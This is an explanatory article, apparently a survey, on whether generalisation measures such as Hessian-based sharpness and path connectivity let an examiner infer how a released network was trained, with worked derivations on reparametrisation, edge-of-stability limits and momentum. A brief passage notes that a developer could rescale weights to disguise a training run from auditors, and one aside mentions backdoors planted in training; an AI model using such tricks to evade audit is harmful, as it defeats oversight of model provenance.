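# Whether sharpness, path connectivity and other generalisation measures can reveal how a model was trained

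## What is being inferred, and what the examiner must have

A generalisation measure is a number that researchers compute from a trained neural network to predict how well it will perform on new data. Two well-known examples, sharpness and path connectivity, also vary with how the developer trained the network. The question here is whether an examiner who has the finished network but knows nothing of its history can use these measures to infer the data and settings that produced it.

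People who use other people's models have a practical reason to infer how those models were trained, because many developers publish a model but keep most of the training recipe to themselves. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. The average was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, though the criteria and the list of companies had also changed. Training data and training compute were among the least disclosed topics. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three influential developers of open models, averaged 30, so publishing a model did not guarantee openness about the rest. When a developer claims to have used a certain dataset or procedure, an auditor would also like some evidence that does not come from the developer's own paperwork.

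### How training turns data into weights

Researchers have done most of the relevant experiments on networks far smaller than those companies' models, and the basic ideas are easiest to see in a small network. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the full recipe for one that classifies images from CIFAR-10. This is a standard collection of colour photographs, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as frog, truck and ship. The network takes in an image and computes ten scores using 127,318 adjustable numbers, called weights. Its answer is the class with the highest score.

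The loss is a number for how badly the network does on an example. Classifiers commonly use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), and one that puts 99% on the correct class has a loss of about 0.01. If w stands for the whole list of weights, and ℓ(w, (x, y)) for the loss on an image x with label y, the training loss is the average over all N training examples:

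L(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(w, (xᵢ, yᵢ))

Training usually starts from random weights and lowers this average by gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose. At each step the computer draws a small random batch of training examples, calculates the gradient g(w) on that batch alone, and moves the weights a short way downhill:

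w ← w − η · g(w)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Ahmed used batches of 128 from 45,000 training images, so one pass through the data took about 350 steps. The optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps) was Adam, which refines the formula above by adjusting the step for each weight separately. Its learning rate began at 0.001 and halved whenever the loss on 5,000 separate validation images stopped improving.

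Learning rate, batch size and choice of optimiser are hyperparameters, meaning settings that Ahmed fixed before training began. Together with the data, the starting weights and the length of training, they make up the network's training properties. Nobody needs these properties to run the finished network, so a developer can leave them out of a release.

Ahmed's network classified 82.36% of 10,000 test images correctly. A network usually performs worse on new images than on its training images, and the difference is the generalisation gap. In terms of loss, the gap is R(w) − L(w), where R(w) is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same source. Researchers can't calculate R(w) exactly because they don't have every image the source might supply, so they estimate it from images kept out of training. *MD tree* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a network that misclassified 17.68%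 of its training images and 28.00% of its validation images, a gap of about ten percentage points.

### From predicting performance to recovering the recipe

Sharpness describes how steeply the loss rises when the weights change slightly; in a flat model, it rises slowly. Path connectivity describes whether a path through weight space joins two trained models without passing through high loss.

Generalisation measures were originally used to predict how well a network would generalise when its training was already known. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 of them. They chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters (batch size, learning rate, optimiser, network depth, network width and two settings that limit overfitting) and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for every combination, 2,187 in all. They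 then checked whether networks with higher values of a measure also had larger generalisation gaps. A measure could use the training data but not a validation set, which would have allowed the gap to be estimated directly. Measures based on sharpness did best overall.

The examiner has the trained network but doesn't know how it was trained. Zhou and colleagues, who aim to diagnose underperforming networks of unknown origin, write a trained network as A(p, n, t), where A is the training procedure, p the number of weights, n the amount of data and t a setting of the optimiser. Their diagnosis must infer something about p, n or t from the trained network. *The Reference Matters* (2026) describes this reversed task more generally as learning to predict an attribute of a model from its weights, using a collection of trained models for which that attribute is known.

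Jiang and colleagues warn that a hyperparameter may change both a measure and the generalisation gap even if the measure has no influence on the gap. This is a problem for anyone who wants to explain generalisation, but not for an examiner who wants to infer how a model was trained. For the examiner, it is enough that the learning rate affects sharpness, whether or not sharpness affects performance. The long argument over whether flat models generalise better therefore matters less here.

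The examiner has a different problem, which is that many recipes can lead to the same number. Sharpness compresses a whole network into one value, while Jiang and colleagues varied seven settings, and a real developer varies more. With m for the measured value, Bayes' rule gives

P(recipe | m) ∝ P(m | recipe) × P(recipe)

The examiner can estimate the first factor on the right by training many networks with known recipes and measuring m on each. The second factor is how common each recipe is, which the examiner cannot learn by measuring the finished network. If m takes similar values under two recipes, the answer will lean towards the more common one.

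### What the examiner needs besides the weights

Some methods need only the weights of the model being examined. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, trained 16,000 small image classifiers with randomly chosen hyperparameters, then trained other networks to predict those choices from the weights. Given a complete set of weights, they could predict five of six properties with fairly high accuracy; the exception was batch size. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) reports that the same approach can predict a network's accuracy without running it on any images. These methods still have to learn from a reference collection of models with known histories, which may have to be large. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) describes an earlier attack that needed 800 reference models for each of two distributions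 to infer which one a model's training data came from.

Sharpness describes how steeply the loss rises, so measuring it requires a loss function and some examples to evaluate it on, as well as the weights. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that takes both the weights and the dataset as inputs. The same weights can have different sharpness on different sets of images. An examiner without the training data might substitute similar images, but training has pushed the weights towards a low point of the training loss, which need not be a low point of the loss on the substitutes. The resulting figure may still be informative, but it is a different quantity, and a threshold learned from the true training data may not apply to it.

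Tan and colleagues call verification "auditing" when the verifier has the training data and "certification" when the verifier does not. For certification they propose a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a developer show that it calculated a sharpness value correctly without revealing the data. The proof assumes that the dataset is authentic, so a developer who could forge the dataset could still pass. It therefore cannot by itself settle a dispute about what the training data were.

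The need for data has a partial exception. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025) found that curvature, a common form of sharpness, can be partly predicted from raw weights, in a test on held-out models. But such a predictor must be trained on models whose curvature someone has already measured with data, so data is still needed for the reference collection, though not for the model under examination.

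Measuring path connectivity requires a second model, and data to evaluate the loss along the path between the two. Zhou and colleagues compared networks that shared a training configuration and differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They had five such networks for every configuration. An examiner with a single released model has no second network to compare it with, and cannot train one without the training recipe, which is what the examiner is trying to infer. Computing time is a smaller obstacle. For one common type of network, Zhou and colleagues needed about 43 seconds to measure sharpness and 20 minutes to measure connectivity, compared with nearly five hours to train the five copies.

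The second model can also be one that already exists, such as another company's release that the examiner suspects is related to the first. This is much more realistic, but the comparison then tests whether the two models share part of their training history, not what learning rate either was trained with.

### How much the examiner hopes to learn

The least demanding task is to compare two models, for example to decide which of two networks with the same design and training data had the larger learning rate. The examiner only has to get the order right, and any influence that acts equally on both networks cancels out.

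Sorting a single model into one of a few kinds is harder, because the examiner needs a boundary that holds across models. Eilertsen and colleagues asked which of three optimisers, or which of five datasets, had been used to train a network. One of Zhou and colleagues' two questions was whether the batch size was too large or too small. That depends on the best batch size for a network of that size with that amount of data, so an examiner who has the correct answer knows whether to raise or lower the batch size, but not what it was.

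Estimating a value is harder still. The learning rates in Eilertsen and colleagues' collection ran from 0.0002 to 0.005, a 25-fold range. To place a network in that range, an examiner would need a measure whose relationship to the learning rate stays the same when other parts of the recipe change. If sharpness always fell as the learning rate rose, but deeper networks were sharper at every learning rate, an examiner couldLorrectly compare any two networks of equal depth and still badly misestimate the learning rate of a network of unfamiliar depth. Success at comparing networks is therefore weak support for a claim about the value.

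### What a fair test requires

A method should be tested on models from training runs that were not used to build it. Eilertsen and colleagues saved 20 snapshots of each network during training, 320,000 in all. Two snapshots from the same run resemble each other for reasons largely unrelated to hyperparameters, such as their shared starting weights. If one were in the reference collection and the other in the test set, a method could score well by matching snapshots from the same run. To avoid this, Eilertsen and colleagues assigned whole networks to either training or testing, with 10,000 for training and 3,000 for testing in their main collection.

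The models must also differ in more than their random seed. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) criticises an existing collection in which the networks share all their hyperparameters and differ only in seed, so predicting from their weights largely means predicting seed noise. A stricter test also uses different training conditions for the models on which a method is built and those on which it is tested. Zhou and colleagues built their method on networks trained with clean labels and tested it on networks whose training data had 10% label noise (wrong labels).

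The examiner must then compare the score with guessing. With five equally common datasets, a blind guess is right one time in five. When one answer is much more common than the others, the fair baseline is to give that answer every time. Ahmed's experiments show that a correct answer can be misleading. He gave the weights of his CIFAR-10 network, as plain text, to the language model Claude Opus 5.5, which named the dataset correctly with 90% confidence. He then scrambled the numbers within each block of weights, which reduced the network's accuracy to 7.78%, worse than chance. Claude still answered CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence, and gave the dataset's popularity as part of its reason. It also answered CIFAR-10 for networks trained on photographs of fast food. These were mostly single runs, and a language model reading weights is not a generalisation measure, but any method tested only on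 popular training recipes could score well by favouring common answers.

Ordinary accuracy figures are the other necessary opponent. Training and validation error cost little to compute, and they too carry traces of how training went. Zhou and colleagues reached 87.7% on the batch-size question with a method that combined sharpness, connectivity and a third measure with training error. A comparable method restricted to training and validation figures scored 14.88 points lower, and it is this margin that one can credit to the additional measures. (Accuracy has weaknesses of its own. As Tan and colleagues point out, a model can do well on test data and still contain a backdoor, a behaviour planted in training that only a particular trigger activates.)

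Even a method that outperforms both alternatives may be measuring the wrong thing. Jiang and colleagues considered a hypothetical measure that depends only on a network's depth. Across their whole collection, its rank correlation with the generalisation gap would be 0.362, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement, which is respectable compared with the real measures. When they compared only networks that differed in a single hyperparameter, and averaged the results over the seven hyperparameters, the figure fell to 0.11. A supposed detector of learning rates could likewise owe its success to depth. The examiner can check by varying only the learning rate and seeing whether the detector still works.

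## How sharpness is calculated, and what changes it without changing the model's behaviour

Most definitions of sharpness start from the Hessian, which describes how the loss curves. The Hessian is a square table with one row and one column for each weight. The gradient lists the slope of the loss along each weight, and each entry of the Hessian is the rate at which one of those slopes changes as one weight changes.

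At a minimum every slope is zero, so for small changes only the curvature matters. If the weights w move by a small amount δ, and H is the Hessian at w, the loss rises by approximately

L(w + δ) − L(w) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

The rise in loss depends on the direction of δ as well as its length. The eigenvectors of H are directions at right angles to one another, and a step of length r along one of them raises the loss by ½λr², where λ is its eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue, λmax, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues, so it reflects the average curvature across directions. If one network has a single eigenvalue of 100 and another has a hundred eigenvalues of 1, with all the rest zero, their traces are equal but the first network's λmax is a hundred times larger.

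Worst-case sharpness needs no Hessian. The examiner chooses a radius ρ and looks for the most damaging change of at most that length:

S_max = max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

Average-case sharpness replaces the worst change with random noise of standard deviation ρ in every weight. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas connecting these definitions. At a minimum, with a small radius, worst-case sharpness is about ½ρ²λmax and average-case sharpness is about ½ρ² times the trace. Away from a minimum, the slope dominates, and worst-case sharpness is roughly ρ times the length of the gradient. An examiner who has to substitute similar images for the training data may therefore be measuring mostly slope.

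### The calculation

Even Ahmed's small CIFAR-10 network, with its 127,318 weights, has a Hessian of about 16 billion entries. Fortunately the examiner never has to write it out. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector v gives the change in the gradient when the weights move in the direction v:

Hv ≈ [∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w)] / ε

for a small number ε. Standard software can calculate this product exactly, at a cost comparable to a few gradient calculations.

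To find the largest eigenvalue, the examiner starts with a random v of length 1, calculates Hv, shrinks or stretches the result back to length 1, and repeats. Each multiplication stretches the part of v that lies along an eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the steepest direction gradually takes over. After ten rounds, a direction with half the top curvature has shrunk about a thousandfold relative to the steepest one. The number vᵀHv then approximates λmax. (If the weights are not at a minimum, H may have a negative eigenvalue of larger size, and the procedure will find that instead.)

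The same products can be used to estimate the trace. If every entry of v is randomly +1 or −1, vᵀHv equals the trace on average, because the off-diagonal contributions cancel. The Lanczos method also uses repeated multiplication, but it draws on the whole sequence of products to estimate many eigenvalues at once. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Rényi Sharpness*, ran it for 15 steps from each of 100 random starts, on 1,000 or 2,000 training images. For worst-case sharpness, the examiner uses gradient ascent to increase the loss while staying within the permitted radius. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that about 20 steps were usually enough.

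The measured sharpness depends on several choices the examiner makes, including which data to use. Andriushchenko and colleagues always used the original training images, even for networks trained on randomly altered copies of them. The choice of loss also matters, since doubling the loss doubles every eigenvalue. For worst-case sharpness, the examiner must also choose a radius and a number of examples, m. The usual procedure finds the worst change separately for each group of m examples and averages the results. Smaller groups tend to give higher values, because each group can have its own worst direction.

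### One function with many sharpness values

A network with two weights is enough to show the main difficulty. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, and its only training example asks it to turn 1 into 1. The loss is

L = ½(ab − 1)²

Every pair with ab = 1 is a minimum, and every such pair computes the same function, because the output depends only on the product. Differentiating twice and setting ab = 1 gives the Hessian

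H = [ b²  1 ; 1  a² ]

with the semicolon separating its two rows. Its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². The zero belongs to the direction along the valley of minima, where the loss does not change. At a = b = 1 the other eigenvalue is 2. At a = 10, b = 0.1 it is 100.01. Within a radius of 0.1, the worst change raises the loss by about 0.01 at the first pair of weights and by about 0.50 at the second, although no input could tell the two networks apart.

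*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that practical networks have the same problem. Many networks apply a function called ReLU between layers, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. One can therefore multiply all the weights in one layer by α and divide those in the next by α without changing any of the network's outputs. This change, called a reparametrisation, divides the second derivatives within the first layer by α² and multiplies those within the next by α². A suitable α can make both the largest eigenvalue and the trace arbitrarily large.

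Considering many eigenvalues instead of one does not solve the problem. For deeper networks, Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can push at least r − n eigenvalues above any bound, where r is the number of non-zero eigenvalues and n is the number of weights in the smallest layer. Worst-case sharpness fails because α can make a layer so small that its total length is no more than ρ, and the permitted changes then include setting the whole layer to zero. The network then gives the same output for every input, usually with a high loss. An older definition, the volume of the region around a minimum in which the loss stays low, is infinite for every minimum of a network that can be rescaled this way. In the two-weight example, the valley ab = 1 goes on forever. Worst-case sharpness restricted to a random subset of directions was the only definition that Dinh and colleagues could not defeat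 by rescaling ReLU layers.

*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes the symmetries of a network with one hidden layer: each hidden unit can have its own scaling factor, rather than sharing one with the whole layer, and the units can swap places. Swapping units doesn't affect sharpness, because it only reorders the rows and columns of the Hessian and leaves its eigenvalues unchanged.

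In the two-weight example, rescaling can raise the sharpness indefinitely but cannot bring it below its value at the balanced point a = b = 1, because a² + b² is at least 2 whenever ab = 1. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) claims that function-preserving changes can also make the trace arbitrarily small, which is false for this example but true for some other designs. Under weight normalisation, for example, a network uses only the direction of a stored vector v and keeps the scale as a separate number. Multiplying v by 10 changes no output but divides the second derivatives with respect to v by 100. Dinh and colleagues point out that such a network can look as flat or as sharp as one likes.

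### Measuring each change relative to its weight

In the two-weight network at a = 10, b = 0.1, a change of 0.1 is trivial for a but doubles b. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, limits each change relative to the size of the weight it affects. If a changes by a fraction p and b by a fraction q, the product becomes

a(1 + p) · b(1 + q) = ab(1 + p)(1 + q)

At a minimum ab = 1, so the loss depends only on p and q. For a small radius, Andriushchenko and colleagues show that this amounts to multiplying each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of the two weights it refers to, then taking the largest eigenvalue. In the example, the entry b² becomes a²b² = 1, the entry a² also becomes 1, and the two entries of 1 become ab = 1. The result is

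[ 1  1 ; 1  1 ]

at every minimum with positive weights. Its eigenvalues are 0 and 2, so a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 now have the same sharpness.

The same argument covers any reparametrisation that multiplies each weight by a fixed positive number. Andriushchenko and colleagues checked which of these occur in two families of image network. In ResNets, adaptive sharpness does not change when weights are rescaled between a normalisation layer and the layer after it, or when the weights just before a normalisation layer are rescaled. The same is true of similar rescalings in vision transformers, though one of them preserves the outputs only approximately, because these networks use a smoother relative of ReLU.

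Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of the classifier's final scores. Once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its scores by a constant greater than one makes it more confident, and as the constant grows, both the cross-entropy loss and adaptive sharpness fall towards zero. The predicted class stays the same, but the probabilities change, so this is not strictly a reparametrisation. One remedy is to divide each example's scores (ten for a CIFAR-10 image) by their standard deviation before calculating the loss.

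Other corrections cover different sets of changes. *A Universal Class of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms* (2024) gives a general method for building a measure that ignores a chosen group of symmetries. One of its examples is the determinant of the Hessian (the product of its eigenvalues), which stays the same when the weights are rescaled by factors whose product is 1. This product includes one factor for each weight, so multiplying a large layer by α and dividing a small one by α does not meet the condition. In the two-weight network, the determinant is zero at every minimum, so it can't distinguish any of them from a minimum of another function with a similar valley.

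A more ambitious approach changes how distance between weights is measured. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures a weight change by how much it alters the model's output probabilities. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) separates two easily confused problems. Moving from a = b = 1 to a = 10, b = 0.1 changes the weights within the same network, whereas storing the logarithm of each weight describes the same network in new coordinates. A change of coordinates can be handled by converting the measure of distance along with everything else, which requires knowing how the old coordinates relate to the new ones. As Dinh and colleagues had anticipated, the Fisher approach assigns zero length to movement along a valley of identical functions, so the examiner needs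 a rule for those directions.

### The extra symmetries of transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have symmetries that adaptive sharpness does not remove. Their attention layers compare a query vector with a key vector to calculate how much one piece of the input should influence another. Two weight matrices, W_Q and W_K, produce these vectors, but the comparison uses only the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Replacing W_Q with W_Q A⁻¹ and W_K with W_K Aᵀ, for any invertible matrix A, leaves this product unchanged. Unlike a rescaling, this replacement mixes the weights with one another.

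Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) calculate in *Hide & Seek* that these symmetries make half of a single attention layer's parameter space redundant when its matrices all measure d by d. Such a layer has 4d² weights. One symmetry acts on the query and key matrices and another on the value and output matrices, and each accounts for d² redundant dimensions.

Suppose A is a rotation. The ordinary largest eigenvalue stays the same, because a rotation preserves lengths and angles, but adaptive sharpness generally changes. The adaptive rule doesn't perturb a weight of exactly zero, but the rotation may make that weight nonzero, and the rule can then perturb it. The adaptive correction therefore solves the rescaling problem but makes sharpness depend on rotation.

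Da Silva and colleagues treat all the weight settings that a symmetry connects as a single point, and measure distance between those points. Their geodesic sharpness is the largest rise in loss within a given distance, following the shortest curves in this space instead of straight lines through the original weights. A first-order approximation to those curves gives adaptive sharpness. They report that the higher-order terms were needed to recover a correlation with generalisation, and that the correlation was strong for both image and language transformers. Several measures of distance are compatible with the symmetries, and they present results for two, so examiners who use geodesic sharpness must record which one they used.

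### Rényi sharpness

Zhang and colleagues discard the overall size of the Hessian and keep only how unevenly its eigenvalues are spread. They take the Hessian for the weights of one layer and divide each eigenvalue λᵢ by the sum of them all, which gives a list of fractions pᵢ adding up to 1. Rényi sharpness is the negative of the Rényi entropy of that list:

−H_α = −(1 / (1 − α)) · log Σᵢ pᵢ^α

Here α is a setting called the order, which controls how much the larger eigenvalues count, rather than the scaling factor it was earlier. If a layer has four eigenvalues, all equal to 4, its Rényi sharpness with α = 0.5 is −1.39. If the eigenvalues are instead 13, 1, 1 and 1, the trace is still 16, but Rényi sharpness rises to −1.00. Multiplying all four eigenvalues by 100 changes neither value.

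This removes the effect of rescaling whole layers, because multiplying a layer by c divides all of its eigenvalues by c². That holds for each layer's own Hessian, but not for the Hessian of the whole network, because rescaling changes the balance between layers. It is also not guaranteed when hidden units are rescaled by different factors or when weights in attention are mixed, since both can stretch some eigenvalues more than others. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that non-linear changes of coordinates alter the measure, but they still describe the shape of the spectrum as intrinsic. That is too strong, because even a linear change can alter the shape. If H has no zero eigenvalues, the coordinates θ = H^(1/2) w make every eigenvalue equal to 1.

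For ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between a layer's Rényi sharpness and the generalisation gap ranged from 0.59 to 0.78, compared with −0.05 for the trace. Zhang and colleagues used the known gaps to choose the order α that gave the highest correlation, and they gave the competing worst-case measures a similar advantage by choosing the best radius. An examiner would have to choose α beforehand, using reference models. The networks differed in learning rate, batch size and weight decay, but the experiment tested whether the measure predicts performance, not whether it can be used to infer those settings.

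### When a sharpness value can count as evidence

A sharpness of 50 can't be interpreted without knowing how sharpness was defined. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Some had been trained with dropout and stochastic depth, which randomly switch off parts of a network during training. Adaptive sharpness clearly separated these models from the others when the models' output scores were standardised, but not otherwise. In experiments on a simpler type of network, they also found that the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian could rank models in opposite orders.

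Sharpness comparisons must also use the same data. If the example for the two-weight network has input 2 and target 2 instead of input 1 and target 1, the same weights still fit perfectly, but the loss becomes ½(2ab − 2)² and every sharpness value above is four times as large. Adaptive sharpness does not correct for this, because it adjusts only for the weights.

Differences between architectures are harder to correct for. Chen, Hadler and colleagues (2026) used *Landscaper*, an open-source package for studying loss landscapes, to compare SchNet and DimeNet++, two network designs that predict properties of molecules. SchNet had the larger trace for one property (281 against 8) and DimeNet++ for another (243 against 7), so neither design was consistently sharper. Some of the traces were negative, including one of −8,611, which cannot happen at a true minimum and suggests that the networks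 had not settled at one or that the estimates were poor. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared only models with the same architecture, on the same training points.

Even with all of this fixed, anyone who can edit the weights can change an unadjusted sharpness value. According to *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?*, a reparametrisation can make the Hessian at any minimum a hundred times larger without changing any prediction. A developer who wanted to disguise a training run could do this just before release. A cryptographic proof that the developer had calculated the sharpness correctly would not expose the change, because the calculation would be correct for the rescaled weights. A developer might also change the value innocently, for instance by merging a normalisation layer into its neighbour to make the model run faster.

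It might seem that an examiner should always use a measure that rescaling cannot affect. But the position of the weights along a valley can itself be evidence of how training went. When gradient descent takes very small steps on the two-weight loss, each step changes a² and b² by the same amount, so the difference c = a² − b² keeps its starting value throughout. At the minimum, where ab = 1, this gives

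a² + b² = √(c² + 4)

If an examiner measures a sharpness of 100.01 and knows that nobody has rescaled the weights, they can conclude that c was 99.99 or −99.99, so training began with two very unequal weights. Adaptive sharpness equals 2 in this example wherever training began, so it gives no evidence about the starting weights. It is still useful for inferring other training properties, and in Andriushchenko and colleagues' experiments it varied with the learning rate.

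## What learning rate, batch size and optimiser leave behind in sharpness

Gradient descent cannot settle in a minimum that is too sharp for its step size, so the learning rate limits how sharp the finished network can be. In the simplest kind of training, an examiner can calculate the learning rate from the sharpness. Sharpness here means λmax, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the training loss.

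### The steepest valley that a learning rate allows

Take a loss with a single weight, L = ½ax², where a is the curvature and the minimum is at x = 0. The slope is ax, so one step of gradient descent gives

x ← x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

Every step multiplies x by the same factor. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a curvature of 30, the factor is −0.5, so the weight jumps over the minimum each time but lands half as far away. With a curvature of 42 the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the weight is about 117 times as far from the minimum as when it started. The boundary between the two cases is a factor of −1, which occurs when ηa = 2. Gradient descent therefore diverges if

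a > 2/η

With many weights, gradient descent along each eigenvector of the Hessian behaves as it does in the one-weight problem, with the eigenvalue in place of a. So training is stable only if the largest eigenvalue is below 2/η.

### Training climbs to the limit

The loss of a real network is not quadratic, so this argument alone doesn't show what its sharpness will be. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured sharpness during training with full-batch gradient descent, which calculates each gradient from the whole training set rather than a random batch. Their main network had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10.

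At a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. Sharpness rose steadily until it reached 200, and the weights then began swinging back and forth along the steepest direction. The swings grew, as the quadratic argument predicts, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. But training did not diverge, and the loss kept falling over long stretches, though it often rose from one step to the next. Sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

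*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (Litman, 2026) credits Damian and colleagues (2023) with proving that the third-order terms of the loss, which a quadratic leaves out, pull the weights back. Near the stability limit, these terms create a feedback loop that reduces sharpness: gradient descent keeps moving towards sharper regions, and the resulting instability keeps pushing it back out.

Cohen and colleagues demonstrated this restraint by changing the learning rate partway through a run. They trained at 2/200 until sharpness settled near 200, then cut the learning rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. Sharpness began to climb at once and stopped only when it reached the new limit of 300. It had therefore stayed near 200 because of the learning rate, not because the network happened to find a region with that sharpness.

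They found the same pattern in eleven small networks trained on the 5,000 images, with both cross-entropy and squared-error loss, and in a small transformer trained on Wikipedia text. They also tested three standard image networks on all of CIFAR-10. For one, a VGG network, they simulated training with steps small enough to avoid instability, and sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay below the limit throughout, gradient descent would need a learning rate under 0.0009 and more than 16,000 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, where the limit is 12.5, the same network finished training in 329 steps. For networks like these, any learning rate a developer would sensibly choose brings sharpness up to the limit.

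### When training reaches the edge, and when it does not

That conclusion depends on the network and the task. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness may rise only slightly in shallow or very wide networks, or when the dataset is small or easy, so it can still be well below 2/η when training ends. Because 2/η only describes networks that reached that limit, an examiner needs to know whether a given network did.

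Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10 for 200,000 steps with ten optimisers, at learning rates from 0.0000001 up to the point where training broke down. Every run started from the same weights and used batches of 4,096 images, large enough for training to behave much as it does with the full dataset. They repeated the comparison on a convolutional network and a small vision transformer.

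As the learning rate increased, the final sharpness fell, rose, and then fell again along the curve that the stability limit predicts. A single sharpness value can therefore match as many as three learning rates. At the lowest rates the loss barely moved in 200,000 steps, so an examiner could rule those out by checking whether the network had learned anything. The middle range is harder to rule out, because networks there have learned something but their sharpness has not reached the stability limit.

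Below the edge, sharpness depends roughly on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Cohen and colleagues found that their main network had the same sharpness after 100 steps at a rate of 0.01 as after 50 steps at 0.02. This did not hold for every architecture; their transformer was one exception. Lee and Lee found that the choice of optimiser also made little difference below the edge, once they corrected for how much each optimiser enlarges its steps. So the sharpness of a network that stopped short of the edge may indicate how far training went, but it cannot distinguish a low learning rate from a short run.

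Litman explains why full-batch gradient descent is drawn towards the limit from any starting point. Let d be the change in the weights at one step, and r the average curvature along that step, with more weight on its beginning. The change in loss is then exactly

−(‖d‖² / 2η) · (2 − ηr)

Adding this up over a whole run gives the total fall in loss, which is finite. If E is the sum of the squared step lengths and ΔL the total fall in loss, then

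average r = 2/η − 2ΔL/E

where longer steps count for more in the average. Suppose the learning rate is 0.05, so the limit is 40, and the loss falls from 2.3 to 0.1. If E is 0.2, the average curvature is only 18. If E is 10, it is 39.6. A run that keeps moving must therefore spend most of its movement near the limit.

Litman's result is about the curvature along the path gradient descent took, whereas an examiner measures λmax at the final weights. If E was large, the result guarantees that sharpness came close to 2/η at some point during training, but not that it was still close when training ended. The examiner also cannot calculate E without a record of the steps.

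### Working backwards from a sharpness of 40

Suppose the examiner knows that a network finished training at the edge of stability, and measures a sharpness of 40. Under plain gradient descent, sharpness at the edge equals 2/η, so the learning rate η was 2/40 = 0.05. But most developers use momentum, which changes the limit.

With heavy-ball momentum, each step repeats a fraction β of the previous step and then adds the usual gradient step. At the limit, the weight in the one-weight example jumps endlessly between c and −c. Each jump has to cover a distance of 2c, but the previous jump went the other way, so momentum pushes the weight 2βc in the wrong direction. The gradient step, whose length is ηac, must make up for both:

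ηac = 2c + 2βc

The limit is therefore (2 + 2β)/η, which matches the formula Cohen and colleagues prove. When β is 0.9, the limit is 3.8/η, so a sharpness of 40 implies a learning rate of 0.095.

Nesterov momentum calculates the gradient at the point to which momentum alone would carry the weight. In the example that point is c + 2βc, where the slope is 1 + 2β times as steep as at c. A smaller curvature can therefore keep the weight jumping, and the limit falls to (2 + 2β)/(η(1 + 2β)). Cohen and colleagues trained networks with both kinds of momentum at several values of β, and in each case sharpness rose to the predicted limit and levelled off.

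Some software multiplies the new gradient by 1 − β before adding it to the momentum, and some does not. With β = 0.9, the multiplication makes every step ten times smaller, so a developer needs a learning rate ten times larger to train the same network.

| Optimiser | Limit on sharpness | Learning rate implied by a sharpness of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 2/η | 0.05 |
| Heavy-ball momentum, β = 0.9 | 3.8/η | 0.095 |
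| The same, with new gradients multiplied by 0.1 | 38/η | 0.95 |
| Nesterov momentum, β = 0.9 | 1.36/η | 0.034 |

The four answers differ by a factor of 28, though all four networks have the same sharpness. An examiner can recover the learning rate from sharpness if they know the optimiser, or tell heavy-ball from Nesterov momentum if they know the learning rate, but can do neither from sharpness alone. Lee and Lee confirmed at a batch size of 4,096 that the limit depends on the optimiser, not the architecture. Their fully connected network, convolutional network and vision transformer reached the edge at different learning rates, but all followed the same curve once there.

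Adam, which Ahmed used for his CIFAR-10 network, is harder to deal with. It divides each weight's step by the size of that weight's past gradients, so the curvature that limits it is the curvature of the rescaled loss. To calculate this, the examiner needs Adam's running record of gradient sizes, which is not part of the network and which a developer need not release.

### How ordinary training breaks the calculation

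Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training. After the cut from 2/200 to 2/300, an examiner who measured sharpness once it had settled at 300 would infer a learning rate of 0.0067, which is correct for the end of the run but wrong for the first 6,000 steps. If training had stopped while sharpness was still rising, at 250, the examiner would infer 0.008, a rate the developer never used. Many schedules lower the rate almost to zero, and the limit on sharpness then rises faster than sharpness can.

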